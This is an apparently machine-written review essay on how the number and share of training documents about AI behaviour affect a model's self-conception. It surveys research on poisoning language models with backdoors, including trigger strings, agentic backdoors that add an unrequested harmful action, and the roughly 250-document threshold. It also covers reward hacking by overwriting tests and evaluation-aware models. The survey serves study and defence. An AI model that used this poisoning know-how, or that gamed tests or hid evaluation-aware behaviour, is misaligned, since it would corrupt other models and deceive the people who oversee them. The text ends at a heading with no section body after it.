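# Small numbers of documents about AI behaviour and their effect on a model's self-conception

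## Documents about AI behaviour and two ways to measure their dose

Language models learn from very large collections of text, some of which is about AI systems, such as news reports, research papers, science fiction and forum arguments about whether chatbots lie. In several experiments, models have come to behave the way such documents describe AI systems behaving. How many documents this takes is far less clear. Suppose that 250 texts in a training corpus describe an AI system that cheats on its tasks. Does a model trained on that corpus cheat more? If the developer keeps those 250 texts and makes the rest of the corpus a hundred times larger, does any effect persist or fade?

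The figure of 250 comes from research on backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular cue sets off), where that many poisoned documents were enough in models of different sizes. A model's general character may not work the same way. The answer matters to developers because some of them now write documents about AI behaviour on purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists three steps in aligning Claude, one of which is training on synthetic documents that agree with Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should think and act. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a modest set will remain effective however large the corpus becomes, whether it consists of good documents from the developer or bad ones that somebody else puts on the web. If the effect depends on the documents' share of the corpus, either set will have to grow with the corpus to remain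 effective.

### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a document, and the training algorithm adjusts it to make the actual next token more likely. This is repeated over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. The result is a base model, which can continue any kind of text in almost any voice. Midtraining is the last part of base-model training, usually on higher-quality data. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat assistant by training it on example dialogues and reinforcing the answers the developer prefers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. Post-training includes some fine-tuning, and many small experiments consist almost entirely of it.

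The training stages differ greatly in size. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used 500 billion tokens for pretraining, 50 billion for midtraining and roughly 4 billion for post-training on example dialogues, so the dialogues made up about 0.7% of the total.

### Descriptions and demonstrations

A descriptive document describes how an AI system behaves without showing the model a dialogue to imitate. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues built a corpus of documents claiming, for example, that Claude "will ALWAYS reward hack when given the chance". Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure while defeating its purpose. The corpus discusses this behaviour at length but contains no examples of it. A demonstration shows the behaviour itself. For reward hacking, it could be a transcript in which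 a user asks for a Python function and the assistant overwrites the test so that it always passes.

Some documents are harder to classify. A short story in which an AI system resists shutdown shows behaviour, but it counts as a description because it gives the model no user request and no reply to copy.

Much of the behaviour at issue belongs to a persona, a character with stable traits and values whose words a model produces. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, give the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends but keeps the same values, and so the same persona, in both settings. The Assistant is the persona that developers train a chat model to present by default.

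A trait is a disposition that shows across ordinary prompts, such as flattering the user whatever the subject. A backdoor is a behaviour that shows only when a trigger is present. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a paper on assistants that absorb habits from human characters in fiction, gives harmless examples of triggered behaviour, in which a model mentions bees or crows after an unrelated cue. Some behaviours fall between the two. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classifies a prompt as a test. This behaviour is conditional, like a backdoor, but it depends on how the model classifies the situation rather than on a fixed string of words.

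For a description to change behaviour, the model has to use a fact from training that the prompt doesn't state, which is called out-of-context learning. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained models on statements that an invented chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. When they then asked Pangolin a question in English, a model could reply in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so and the prompt did not mention German.

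### Manufacturing the documents

Writing about AI on the open web is too mixed for a controlled experiment, so researchers usually have a language model write the texts. This method, synthetic document fine-tuning, continues a model's training on machine-written texts that resemble pretraining data and assert chosen claims. The corpus of Donnelly and colleagues is a convenient example because they report the numbers at each step.

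The researchers started from a description of a fictional world in which a company called Guild AI develops a family of models, the X100 series, that add the section sign whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They drew 11 key facts from this description. For each fact, their GPT-4.1 pipeline produced 75 types of document and 40 document ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. It then wrote up to 10 documents per idea. The finished corpus held 164,470 documents and about 90 million tokens.

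In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used the method to implant false facts about the world and added a step in which the language model criticises and revises each draft. Revision helped most when it made a text agree better with the intended story and state the claim more directly. Making the text look realistic helped much less, and attributing the claims to famous people and institutions made no difference. Variety in the documents hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirectly related tasks. The same number of documents can therefore have quite different effects.

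In the last step, the researchers train an existing model on the documents as though they were more pretraining text. Slocum and colleagues put a tag in front of each document, did not train the model to predict the tag, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model brought up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. The web pages were therefore added to prevent this rather than to measure dilution, and synthetic documents made up half of the mix.

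The texts can be elaborate. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) includes part of a mock magazine essay that opens with a well-known 2016 OpenAI demonstration, in which an AI agent playing a boat-racing game drove in circles for bonus points and ignored the finish line. The essay then claims that the discovery of such loopholes later became a foundation of trustworthy AI.

### What a model says and what it does

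A model's self-conception includes both what it says about itself and how it acts when a user addresses it as itself, and experimenters have to measure the two separately. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire about habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing too often, and compared their answers with ratings of 2,500 samples of open-ended behaviour. The raters were 151 people and a panel of language models, and the people's ratings agreed fairly well with the panel's (an average correlation of 0.51). The models' self-reports barely correlated with the human ratings (0.09, with a confidence interval that includes zero). Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

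*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found much the same with human personality traits and behavioural tasks. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reviews a series of such comparisons, including some on value-laden decisions and moral choices.

These comparisons used models that had not been trained on special documents, so they cannot show whether a document that changes one side leaves the other unchanged. Jose and Stastny's experiment comes closer. Models that learn to reward hack often become misaligned in other ways too, and a prompt that permits the hacking during training largely prevents this. They tested whether documents could have the same effect as the prompt. After training on about 56,000 texts that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct endorsed that view in direct questions and in adversarial debate, and approved more of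 its own hacks. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding problems where it could cheat. It became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents (scores per training run were 0.37 to 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36), even though its earlier answers had suggested that the documents worked.

A model may also have learned a description without applying it to itself. Donnelly and colleagues' documents are about the X100 series, and their model, Qwen3.5-27B, is an X100 only if someone tells it so. After a further round of fine-tuning, the model put the section sign in 0.5% of its answers on one multiple-choice safety test. The rate was 18.9% when a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) identified it as an X100. The line made less difference on MMLU, a general-knowledge test that looks very much like a test, where the rate was 90.8%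 without the line and 99.7% with it.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose a reason why a text about some other AI system would affect the Assistant, and credit the general idea to earlier writers. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting the rest of a speech by Barack Obama, or of a story about two rival colleagues, requires some model of the people in it. Post-training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Training examples then serve as evidence of what the Assistant is like. Both dialogues and plain statements about the Assistant supply this evidence, which is how Marks and colleagues explain the Pangolin result.

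A model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, which makes everything in the corpus about AIs relevant, including HAL 9000 and the Terminator. When the three researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about concealing a secret goal, the model continued with the goal of making paperclips, a stock motive in stories of AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal.

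Two experiments fit the account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and found that directions from early in pretraining still steer the model after post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on synthetic documents with different specifications of the model's character, then gave both identical alignment fine-tuning. The models' values differed according to the specification.

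Other findings fit the account by Marks and colleagues less well. *Story Imprinting* points out that quirks like the bees and crows are unlikely to belong to any coherent character from pretraining. Minder and colleagues found that a persona installed in pretraining helped much less when the post-training dialogues did not match it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. It treats descriptions of AI as evidence but does not specify how much of this evidence a model needs or how much other text can outweigh it.

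### Count, share and other measures of dose

The count, *n*, is the number of documents that carry the claim or behaviour under study. The share is the count divided by all training documents, *n*/(*n* + *N*), where *N* is the number of other documents. For example, 250 such documents make up 0.025% of a corpus of one million documents and 0.00025% of a corpus of 100 million. If the effect depends on the count, those 250 documents should affect models trained on either corpus equally, but if it depends on the share, the larger corpus would need 25,000 of them to have the same effect.

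The share within the context divides the count by only the documents that concern the same subject or contain the same cue, since the whole corpus may be the wrong denominator. Suppose the million documents include 750 other texts about AI systems, so that the 250 make up a quarter of the texts on that subject. If the additional 99 million documents are all about cookery and football, the 250 are still a quarter. If the other texts about AI instead multiply a hundredfold as the corpus grows, the 250 drop to about 0.33%.

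Documents vary in length, so many researchers report token counts, which can differ greatly from document counts as a measure of dose. Jose and Stastny used about a third as many documents as Donnelly and colleagues but more than twice as much text (200 million tokens against 90 million). Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10% of their pretraining documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each, so they added only about 0.55% to the total number of tokens.

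The number of exposures is how often a document appears in training, repeats included. Hu and colleagues, for instance, trained on their corpus three times. A repeat sometimes has less effect than a new document. Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed and replaced 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones. This did not reduce belief in the more plausible falsehoods, but the rate of belief in one claim that contradicted basic knowledge fell from 80% to 50%. Berglund and colleagues found a larger difference. Their models failed almost completely when each description of a chatbot was repeated in identical words, and paraphrasing the descriptions fixed this.

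Position, the point in training at which the documents arrive, also matters. Minder and colleagues isolate its effect unusually well, because they gave two models exactly the same reflections, one throughout pretraining and the other only in midtraining. In their larger models, the early version did about 19 percentage points better on moral dilemmas with a risky option, but the late version was better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Tice and colleagues, working with descriptions of AI, found that late insertion shifted their base models more. Position also changes the documents' share of the text in a given training stage. The 500 million tokens of late synthetic text used by Tice and colleagues are about 0.09% of all base-model training, but 1% of midtraining and half of the short, one-billion-token final stage they tried as an alternative.

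Most experiments change several of these quantities together. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 synthetic documents and found that belief in the implanted fact typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. If they followed their usual recipe of one web page per synthetic document, the synthetic share stayed at one half while the count, the tokens and the length of training all rose, so the apparent threshold can't be attributed to the count alone. The experiment also doesn't show what 10,000 such documents would do among ten million web pages. And the implanted claims concerned matters like the right oven temperature for a cake rather than the model's own character.

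For claims about AI systems, Tice and colleagues frame the question in terms of an alignment prior, the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when prompted to act as a particular persona. Their synthetic documents, at about one per cent of the training tokens, shifted that prior in models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial models. Tice and colleagues leave other questions to future work, including "whether fixed data quantities suffice for influencing alignment priors".

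## Why backdoors follow the count, and when a trait would follow the share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether a fixed number of documents is enough to install a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, they put the same few hundred poisoned documents into corpora of very different sizes. The number of poisoned documents, rather than their percentage of the corpus, predicted whether the backdoor worked. Later experiments mostly found the same, although the number needed varied widely between them.

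There is much less evidence of this kind for traits. The backdoor results are still useful, because explaining why backdoors follow the count also suggests when a trait would not.

### 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model read about 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, which uses computing power efficiently. The smallest model therefore read 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers ran every configuration with three random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a training run). Including some variations in corpus size, they trained 72 models.

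The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger string. The researchers chose it because they could measure it in a base model, before any chat training. They measured perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is from one token to the next, which is very high for gibberish. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size, but with 100 the backdoor failed.

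The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's, so the share fell more than twentyfold with no visible loss of effect. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, and so after similar numbers of poisoned documents. Their timing was most similar in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

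The larger models in this comparison read more clean text, but they also learn from fewer examples, so stronger dilution and faster learning may have cancelled out. To check, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. The attack's success rate stayed similar across this fourfold range. Beyond that range, some cancelling out remains possible in the models trained from scratch, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that size may help the poison if clean data dampens it slightly.

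A second set of experiments held model size fixed. The researchers took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published its intermediate versions, and resumed its pretraining from halfway. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor worked about equally well in runs that had seen the same number of them, whatever the share.

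The researchers also started from three points in Pythia's original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (a batch is the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment). Four fully poisoned batches produced a strong backdoor from all three points, although the last version had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

Some results from Pythia suggest that the number of poisoned examples isn't the only factor. When a batch contained many poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a batch with many poisoned examples uses them all in one update. Later training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had distributed the poisoned examples. They tried only three mixtures, though,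 and don't claim a pattern.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it would refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. For the language-switching backdoor, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in data sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

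The required number of poisoned examples is "near-constant" rather than constant because in fine-tuning it grows slightly with the size of the data set. Souly and colleagues searched for formulas that relate success to the number of poisoned examples and the size of the data set. For pretraining, the formula didn't depend on the size of the data set. For fine-tuning it did, but the required number grew only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the size. On their formula for Llama, increasing the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required number by between three and four. They warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact form is tentative.

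The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the model, mattered far more. In data sets of 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's backdoor needed 20 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate at the highest learning rate, and 90 poisoned examples at the lowest. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the success rate of Llama's backdoor close to zero.

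Examples that contradicted the backdoor weakened it faster than ordinary ones did. The researchers took GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the German backdoor and trained them further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened a backdoor that 90 or 180 poisoned examples had installed.

The design of the Llama experiment limits what it can show about traits. For every poisoned example, the data also included a harmful request without the trigger, which the model refused. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, so half of the harmful requests still ended in compliance and half in refusal. The experiment therefore shows that harmless instructions barely dilute the backdoor, but not what a hundred times more refusals would have done.

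*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a smaller fine-tuning study, also supports a constant count. The threshold was about 50 poisoned examples for data sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, the rate at which models began their answer with "Sure" after the trigger rose sharply to nearly 100%.

### Varying count and share separately

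The most direct test of count against share in fine-tuning is *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3-4B 161 times to act as a software agent with a backdoor. Once the system date reached a chosen year, the agent would add a harmful action that nobody had requested. The study varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181. It counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of the prompts with the trigger.

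No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Installation became common at about 1,000 examples. When the researchers grouped the runs by share instead, they found no steady trend.

A large share therefore could not make up for a low count. The evidence here is weaker that a sufficient count works with any amount of clean data, because that amount varied only fourfold. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, which varied it a hundredfold, are better evidence for that claim.

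Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. In one configuration, four runs that differed only in random seed ended with almost the same training loss (the average prediction error), but their backdoors fired on anywhere from 23% to 99.7% of triggered prompts. A single run at a given dose can therefore be misleading.

The benign examples did affect how models behaved on prompts without the trigger. Of the 36 models that learned the action from training data with no more poisoned than benign examples, 31 performed it on at most 2% of those prompts. Of the 27 that learned it from data with more poisoned than benign examples, only 7 stayed within that limit. The number of poisoned examples determined whether a model learned the action, while their ratio to benign examples strongly influenced whether the model performed it only when triggered. An action that also appears on ordinary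 prompts is closer to a trait than to a backdoor, so proportions matter for trait-like behaviour even in this experiment.

### How far the figure of 250 reaches

The thresholds so far are about 50, between 50 and 90, between 100 and 250, and near 1,000. Each is roughly constant within its own experiment, but no single number holds across experiments. Even in an otherwise identical setting, the count alone doesn't determine the success rate. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) found success rates from 3% to 80% for equally large sets of poisoned examples drawn from the same pool.

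A more serious limit appeared in October 2026 in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), who did not write the reward-hacking documents, pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. These documents stated in ordinary prose that a certain cue calls for a certain command. The researchers then gave each model complete and clean post-training as a command-line agent, and counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contained the command.

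After post-training, 250 documents had no effect in any of the five runs that used them. With 2,500 documents, the highest rate was 1.4%. With 50,000 documents, the final rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each model was trained on a corpus suited to its size. These rates follow neither the count, which was the same for all three models, nor the share, which fell as the models grew.

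Each of these results also comes from a single run. At a higher dose, three seeds of the same 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 3.8% to 20%, so much of the irregularity could be noise. The zeros don't contradict the earlier success with 250 documents, because getting a model to produce gibberish straight after pretraining is easier than getting it to produce a specific command after several further stages of training. But they do show that nobody should apply the 250-document figure to another behaviour without testing it.

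In the same experiments, Hu, Hu and colleagues compared documents that state the rule with dialogues that demonstrate it, at a dose of 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. When the trigger was a family of ordinary file paths, the final success rate in the largest model was 92.7% for the statements and 3.2% for the demonstrations. The researchers suggest that clean dialogues overwrite a learned pattern of response more easily than a learned fact. If so, descriptive documents could have more durable effects than their indirectness suggests, at least when they tie a behaviour to a specific cue.

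For behaviour without a cue, one experiment suggests that the effect depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to favour a particular religion in ordinary conversation, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

### Candidate rule one: frequency within the context

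Two simple accounts of learning explain why a cue might make this difference, and each leads to a rule for traits. Both rules follow from the accounts' assumptions, and no experiment has yet established either of them for a model's self-conception.

The first account starts from the training objective. Suppose that a context *c* occurs many times in the corpus and that a behaviour follows it in a fraction *q* of cases. The model gives the behaviour a probability *p*. Its average prediction error in this context is

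−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*).

The error is smallest where its slope is zero, which requires *q*/*p* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) and therefore *p* = *q*. A model that minimises its error therefore learns to produce the behaviour as often as the corpus does in that context. If *n* documents with the context show the behaviour and *M* show something else, the model approaches *n*/(*n* + *M*), the share within the context, which doesn't depend on the rest of the corpus.

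A trigger is a context that the attacker invented. If the trigger string occurs in 250 documents and gibberish follows it every time, the share of gibberish in that context is 100%. Adding another hundred billion tokens of clean text leaves the share at 100%, provided the string doesn't appear in that text.

The formula would also give 100% for a single poisoned document, yet 100 documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments. This is because the formula describes a model that has finished learning, whereas real training changes the model a little with each batch. Each poisoned document shifts it towards the backdoor, and clean documents hardly reverse the shift because they don't contain the trigger. Success therefore depends on the number and size of these shifts. This agrees with the finding that a lower learning rate requires more poisoned examples, and with the suspicion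 that successive adjustments matter more than the raw number of examples.

A theoretical analysis by Seddik and Seddik (2026), *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, shows how a trigger's distinctiveness can compensate for its rarity. It considers a single artificial neuron that sorts data points into two classes, where a share π of one class carries a trigger of strength α and the wrong label. The backdoor's success depends on πα² if the neuron uses fixed features, and on πα⁴ if it can learn a feature that detects the trigger.

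If the attacker's share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger has to become 10 times stronger to compensate when the features are fixed, but only about 3.2 times stronger when the feature is learned. This model is far simpler than a language model, and its formulas always depend on the share, so they don't show that a constant number of documents is enough. They do make it less surprising that a conspicuous string can still work as a trigger at a share of 0.00016%.

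The context "AI assistant" is much more crowded than the context of an invented string. Take a corpus of 500 million documents, 9.3% of which concern AI. That makes 46.5 million documents about AI. Now compare two sets of 250 documents in this corpus:

- The first set describes an invented assistant with a name that occurs nowhere else. Within the context of that name, its share is 100%.
- The second set makes the same claims about AI systems in general. Its share of the documents about AI is about 0.0005%, or one in 186,000. To reach even 1% of them, it would have to grow to about 465,000 documents.

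The two sets have the same count and the same share of the whole corpus. If the rule is right, neither figure predicts their effect.

The second calculation may be too pessimistic, because most texts about AI have no bearing on a given trait. An article about chip exports, for example, doesn't contradict the claim that chatbots cheat on their tasks. If one in a thousand of the 46.5 million documents deals with the question, the 250 documents equal about half a per cent of those 46,500. The rule gives a definite prediction only once we specify which documents belong to the context, and that in effect depends on the trained model.

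In *SilentCall*, the training data never paired the harmful action with an earlier date, so a model that separated the two kinds of date perfectly would never have taken that action without the trigger. Many models trained on more poisoned than benign examples still did, presumably because they partly treated all the requests as one context. The results in *Phantom Transfer* fit the rule more easily. A question about the model's favourite religion has no special cue, so all the fine-tuning examples plausibly belong to the context, and the share was 40% in both data sets.

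Descriptions also require out-of-context learning, which the formula doesn't cover. Strictly, training on a document that says AI systems cheat only makes the model more likely to predict that claim.

### Candidate rule two: evidence about a hidden persona

The second account takes up the idea by Marks and colleagues that training documents are evidence of what the Assistant is like. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the Assistant has a certain trait. Before training on the documents, the model has some prior odds for *H*. Each document then has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that document if *H* is true divided by its probability if *H* is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading all the documents are the prior odds multiplied by all the ratios. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

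log odds = log prior odds + the sum of the log likelihood ratios.

Researchers have used this formula for personas before, but for text in the prompt rather than for training. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models how a language model adopts a persona as it sees more examples of that persona's answers. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) offers a similar interpretation, explicitly as speculation, in which the model begins with most of its belief on the Assistant and moves towards another role as it reads text typical of that role. The evidence was that a model without the role prompt gave such text low probability at first, then higher probability as it read more. We are assuming that documents in training add up in the same way.

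Suppose the prior odds of the trait are 1 to 1,000 and each document has a ratio of 1.05, meaning it is only slightly more likely if the Assistant has the trait. The odds become even after about 142 documents, since ln(1,000) / ln(1.05) ≈ 141.6. The probability of the trait rises fairly abruptly around that point, from about 12% after 100 documents to 95% after 200 and 99.5% after 250. An experimenter who tried only 100 and 250 documents would see what looks like a threshold.

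The result depends strongly on the weight of each document. Reaching even odds takes about 695 documents if the ratio is 1.01 instead of 1.05, and 18 if it is 1.5. The prior matters less. If the trait starts at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the number only doubles, to about 284. These inputs are invented, so the similarity between 142 and the thresholds for backdoors is a coincidence.

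Neutral text has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so a billion recipes would leave the odds unchanged. Contrary text lowers the odds. If 100 documents count against the trait as strongly as the others count for it, the model needs 100 more supporting documents to offset them, which raises the number required from about 142 to about 242.

In this account, the outcome depends on the surplus of supporting documents over contrary ones, which can look like a rule about counts or a rule about shares. In a corpus of one million documents with 100 contrary ones, the developer needs 242 supporting documents for even odds, a surplus of 142. If the corpus grows to 100 million and the new text is all about cookery, 242 are still enough. If the contrary documents grow with the corpus to 10,000, the developer needs 10,142. The fixed surplus of 142 is then negligible, and the number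 needed grows almost in proportion to the corpus. The web keeps producing text that contradicts a trait, so in practice the trait would follow the share.

The sum is valid only if the documents are independent, given the hypothesis. Paraphrases and repeats are not, so 250 rewordings of one press release provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one document than of 250 independent ones. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that, in general, simple multiplication overcounts dependent evidence. If the 250 documents were ten versions each of 25 original texts, and the extra versions added no evidence, the odds would rise from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 295.

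Even when none are obvious copies, later documents may add less evidence than earlier ones. *Belief Dynamics* includes such a discount for examples in a prompt. As an extreme illustration, if the total evidence grew with the square root of the number of documents, reaching even odds would take about 20,000 documents instead of 142.

Actual training also departs from this ideal in the other direction. A careful reader would learn almost nothing from a paraphrase, but the models in the experiments by Berglund and colleagues needed paraphrases to learn the descriptions at all. Gradient-based training has no built-in step for detecting that two texts come from the same source. Synthetic documents, which are usually hundreds of variations on a few facts, could therefore affect the model less or more than the formula implies.

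The formula also assumes that all the documents are about the same persona. A report of one company's chatbot lying to a customer is evidence about that chatbot and perhaps weak evidence about chatbots generally. If a model distinguishes between AI systems, most writing about AI has a ratio close to 1 for its own Assistant, whether favourable or not. Chat training would then provide much of the evidence about the Assistant, since the dialogues show it directly.

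### What the rules predict for a trait

Under both rules, the effect doesn't depend on share of the whole corpus. Adding unrelated text lowers that share but changes neither the frequency within the context nor the balance of evidence, so both rules predict that it has no effect. The backdoor experiments therefore can't distinguish between the rules, because almost all the text that researchers added in the work on 250 documents was unrelated to the trigger.

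The frequency rule and the evidence rule give different results when supporting and contrary documents increase together. With 242 supporting and 100 contrary documents, 71% of the relevant text supports the trait, and in the worked example the odds are even. If a developer multiplies both numbers by ten, the percentage stays at 71, and the rate expected under the frequency rule doesn't change either. But the surplus of supporting documents grows from 142 to 1,420, which makes the trait almost certain under the evidence rule.

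Draganov and colleagues came close to running this test when they doubled both the poisoned and the clean examples and saw no gain. Their result favours the frequency rule, but only for a covert preference that a model acquired from demonstrations in fine-tuning. None of these experiments includes such a comparison for descriptions of AI in pretraining.

Both rules also leave out the order of training. Training on unrelated text after the documents can erode what the model has learned from them, as it did with the backdoors in Pythia and Llama, though in some cases clean data can strengthen a backdoor. The predictions in the table therefore assume that the added text is mixed evenly with the rest.

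| Addition to the corpus | Frequency within the context | Accumulating evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text, such as recipes or football reports | No change, because the text lies outside the context. | No change, because each document has a likelihood ratio of 1. |
| Contrary text about AI | The trait weakens in proportion. If 250 of 1,000 relevant documents support it, another 1,000 contrary ones lower the rate from 25% to 12.5%. | Each contrary document cancels one supporting document of equal weight. In the worked example, 100 of them raise the number needed from about 142 to about 242. |
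| A unique name for the AI system in the documents | The documents have the context to themselves, so a fixed count is enough in a corpus of any size. The behaviour may appear only under that name. | Other writing about AI carries little weight against the claim, so a fixed count is enough. The documents are weak evidence about the Assistant unless the model connects the name with itself. |

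## How a description becomes behaviour: fictional assistants and the model's own name

In the first experiments on descriptions of AI systems, researchers invented the systems, so the systems' names appeared nowhere else. Berglund and colleagues, for example, trained models on statements about an invented system called Pangolin. Many people write about commercial models, by contrast, but their descriptions can change a model's replies only if training connects the name in the documents with the character that answers the user.

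### Seven invented chatbots

Berglund and colleagues invented seven fictional chatbots, each with an animal's name and a single task. They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of the chatbots, then prompted the models with a chatbot's name and an input, but not the task. They measured the percentage of inputs on which the model performed that chatbot's task, averaged over the seven chatbots.

The first attempt used one sentence per chatbot, copied 300 times. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored at most 6%, against 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading of one task. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and the score rose to 17%. In a data set of fixed size, the model beat an untrained one even when only a tenth of the descriptions were paraphrases and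 the rest were copies.

Demonstrations also helped, although none showed a task from the test. The researchers added three more chatbots, each with 300 descriptions and 50 demonstrations of its behaviour, which brought the data set to 3,150 documents. The demonstrations did not show how Pangolin or the other original chatbots behave, but they could teach the model that a chatbot's description predicts its replies. With them, the score reached 37%. Demonstrations without paraphrases had no effect.

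The four GPT-3 models scored 10%, 14%, 29% and 37%, from smallest to largest. Even the smallest learned to state the descriptions correctly when asked, so this early experiment already showed that a model can describe a behaviour without reliably producing it. Part of the gain with size came from larger models being better at the tasks in general, since the small models also did worse when the description was in the prompt.

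The average hides an enormous spread between the chatbots:

| Chatbot | Task | Score of the largest GPT-3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Reply to everything with a fixed sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest | 100% |
| Raccoon | Give the opposite of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 60% |
| Narwhal | Say whether a text is positive or negative | 10% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in a text | 10% |
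| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% |

All seven fictional assistants had the same number of descriptions and the same share of the data, so neither explains why one assistant's behaviour always appeared and another's never did. Pangolin, the best-known example from this research, failed completely under the standard prompt.

A harder test replaced the chatbot's name with an alias such as "Latent's AI assistant", after the fictitious company that makes Pangolin. The training data now held 5,300 documents, including 200 per chatbot that linked its name to its aliases without mentioning the task. To succeed, a model had to combine what it had learned from two separate documents. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters had the best average score, 9%, and scores on most tasks stayed close to zero. The exception was answering in German, which the GPT-3 models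 did on most inputs with one wording of the prompt.

Descriptions that rarely affect a model's behaviour in a direct test can still affect it after further training. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the descriptions and then trained it by reinforcement learning to write film reviews as Pangolin. A review received up to one point for a positive tone and ten more if it was in German, which the prompt never mentioned. After 500 training steps, models that had seen the 300 descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time. Models trained on the same data without those descriptions never got the bonus. The descriptions seem to have made German just likely enough for reinforcement learning to amplify it. Testing a model straight after training it on a small set of documents could therefore underestimate their effect.

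### Web text and unreliable sources

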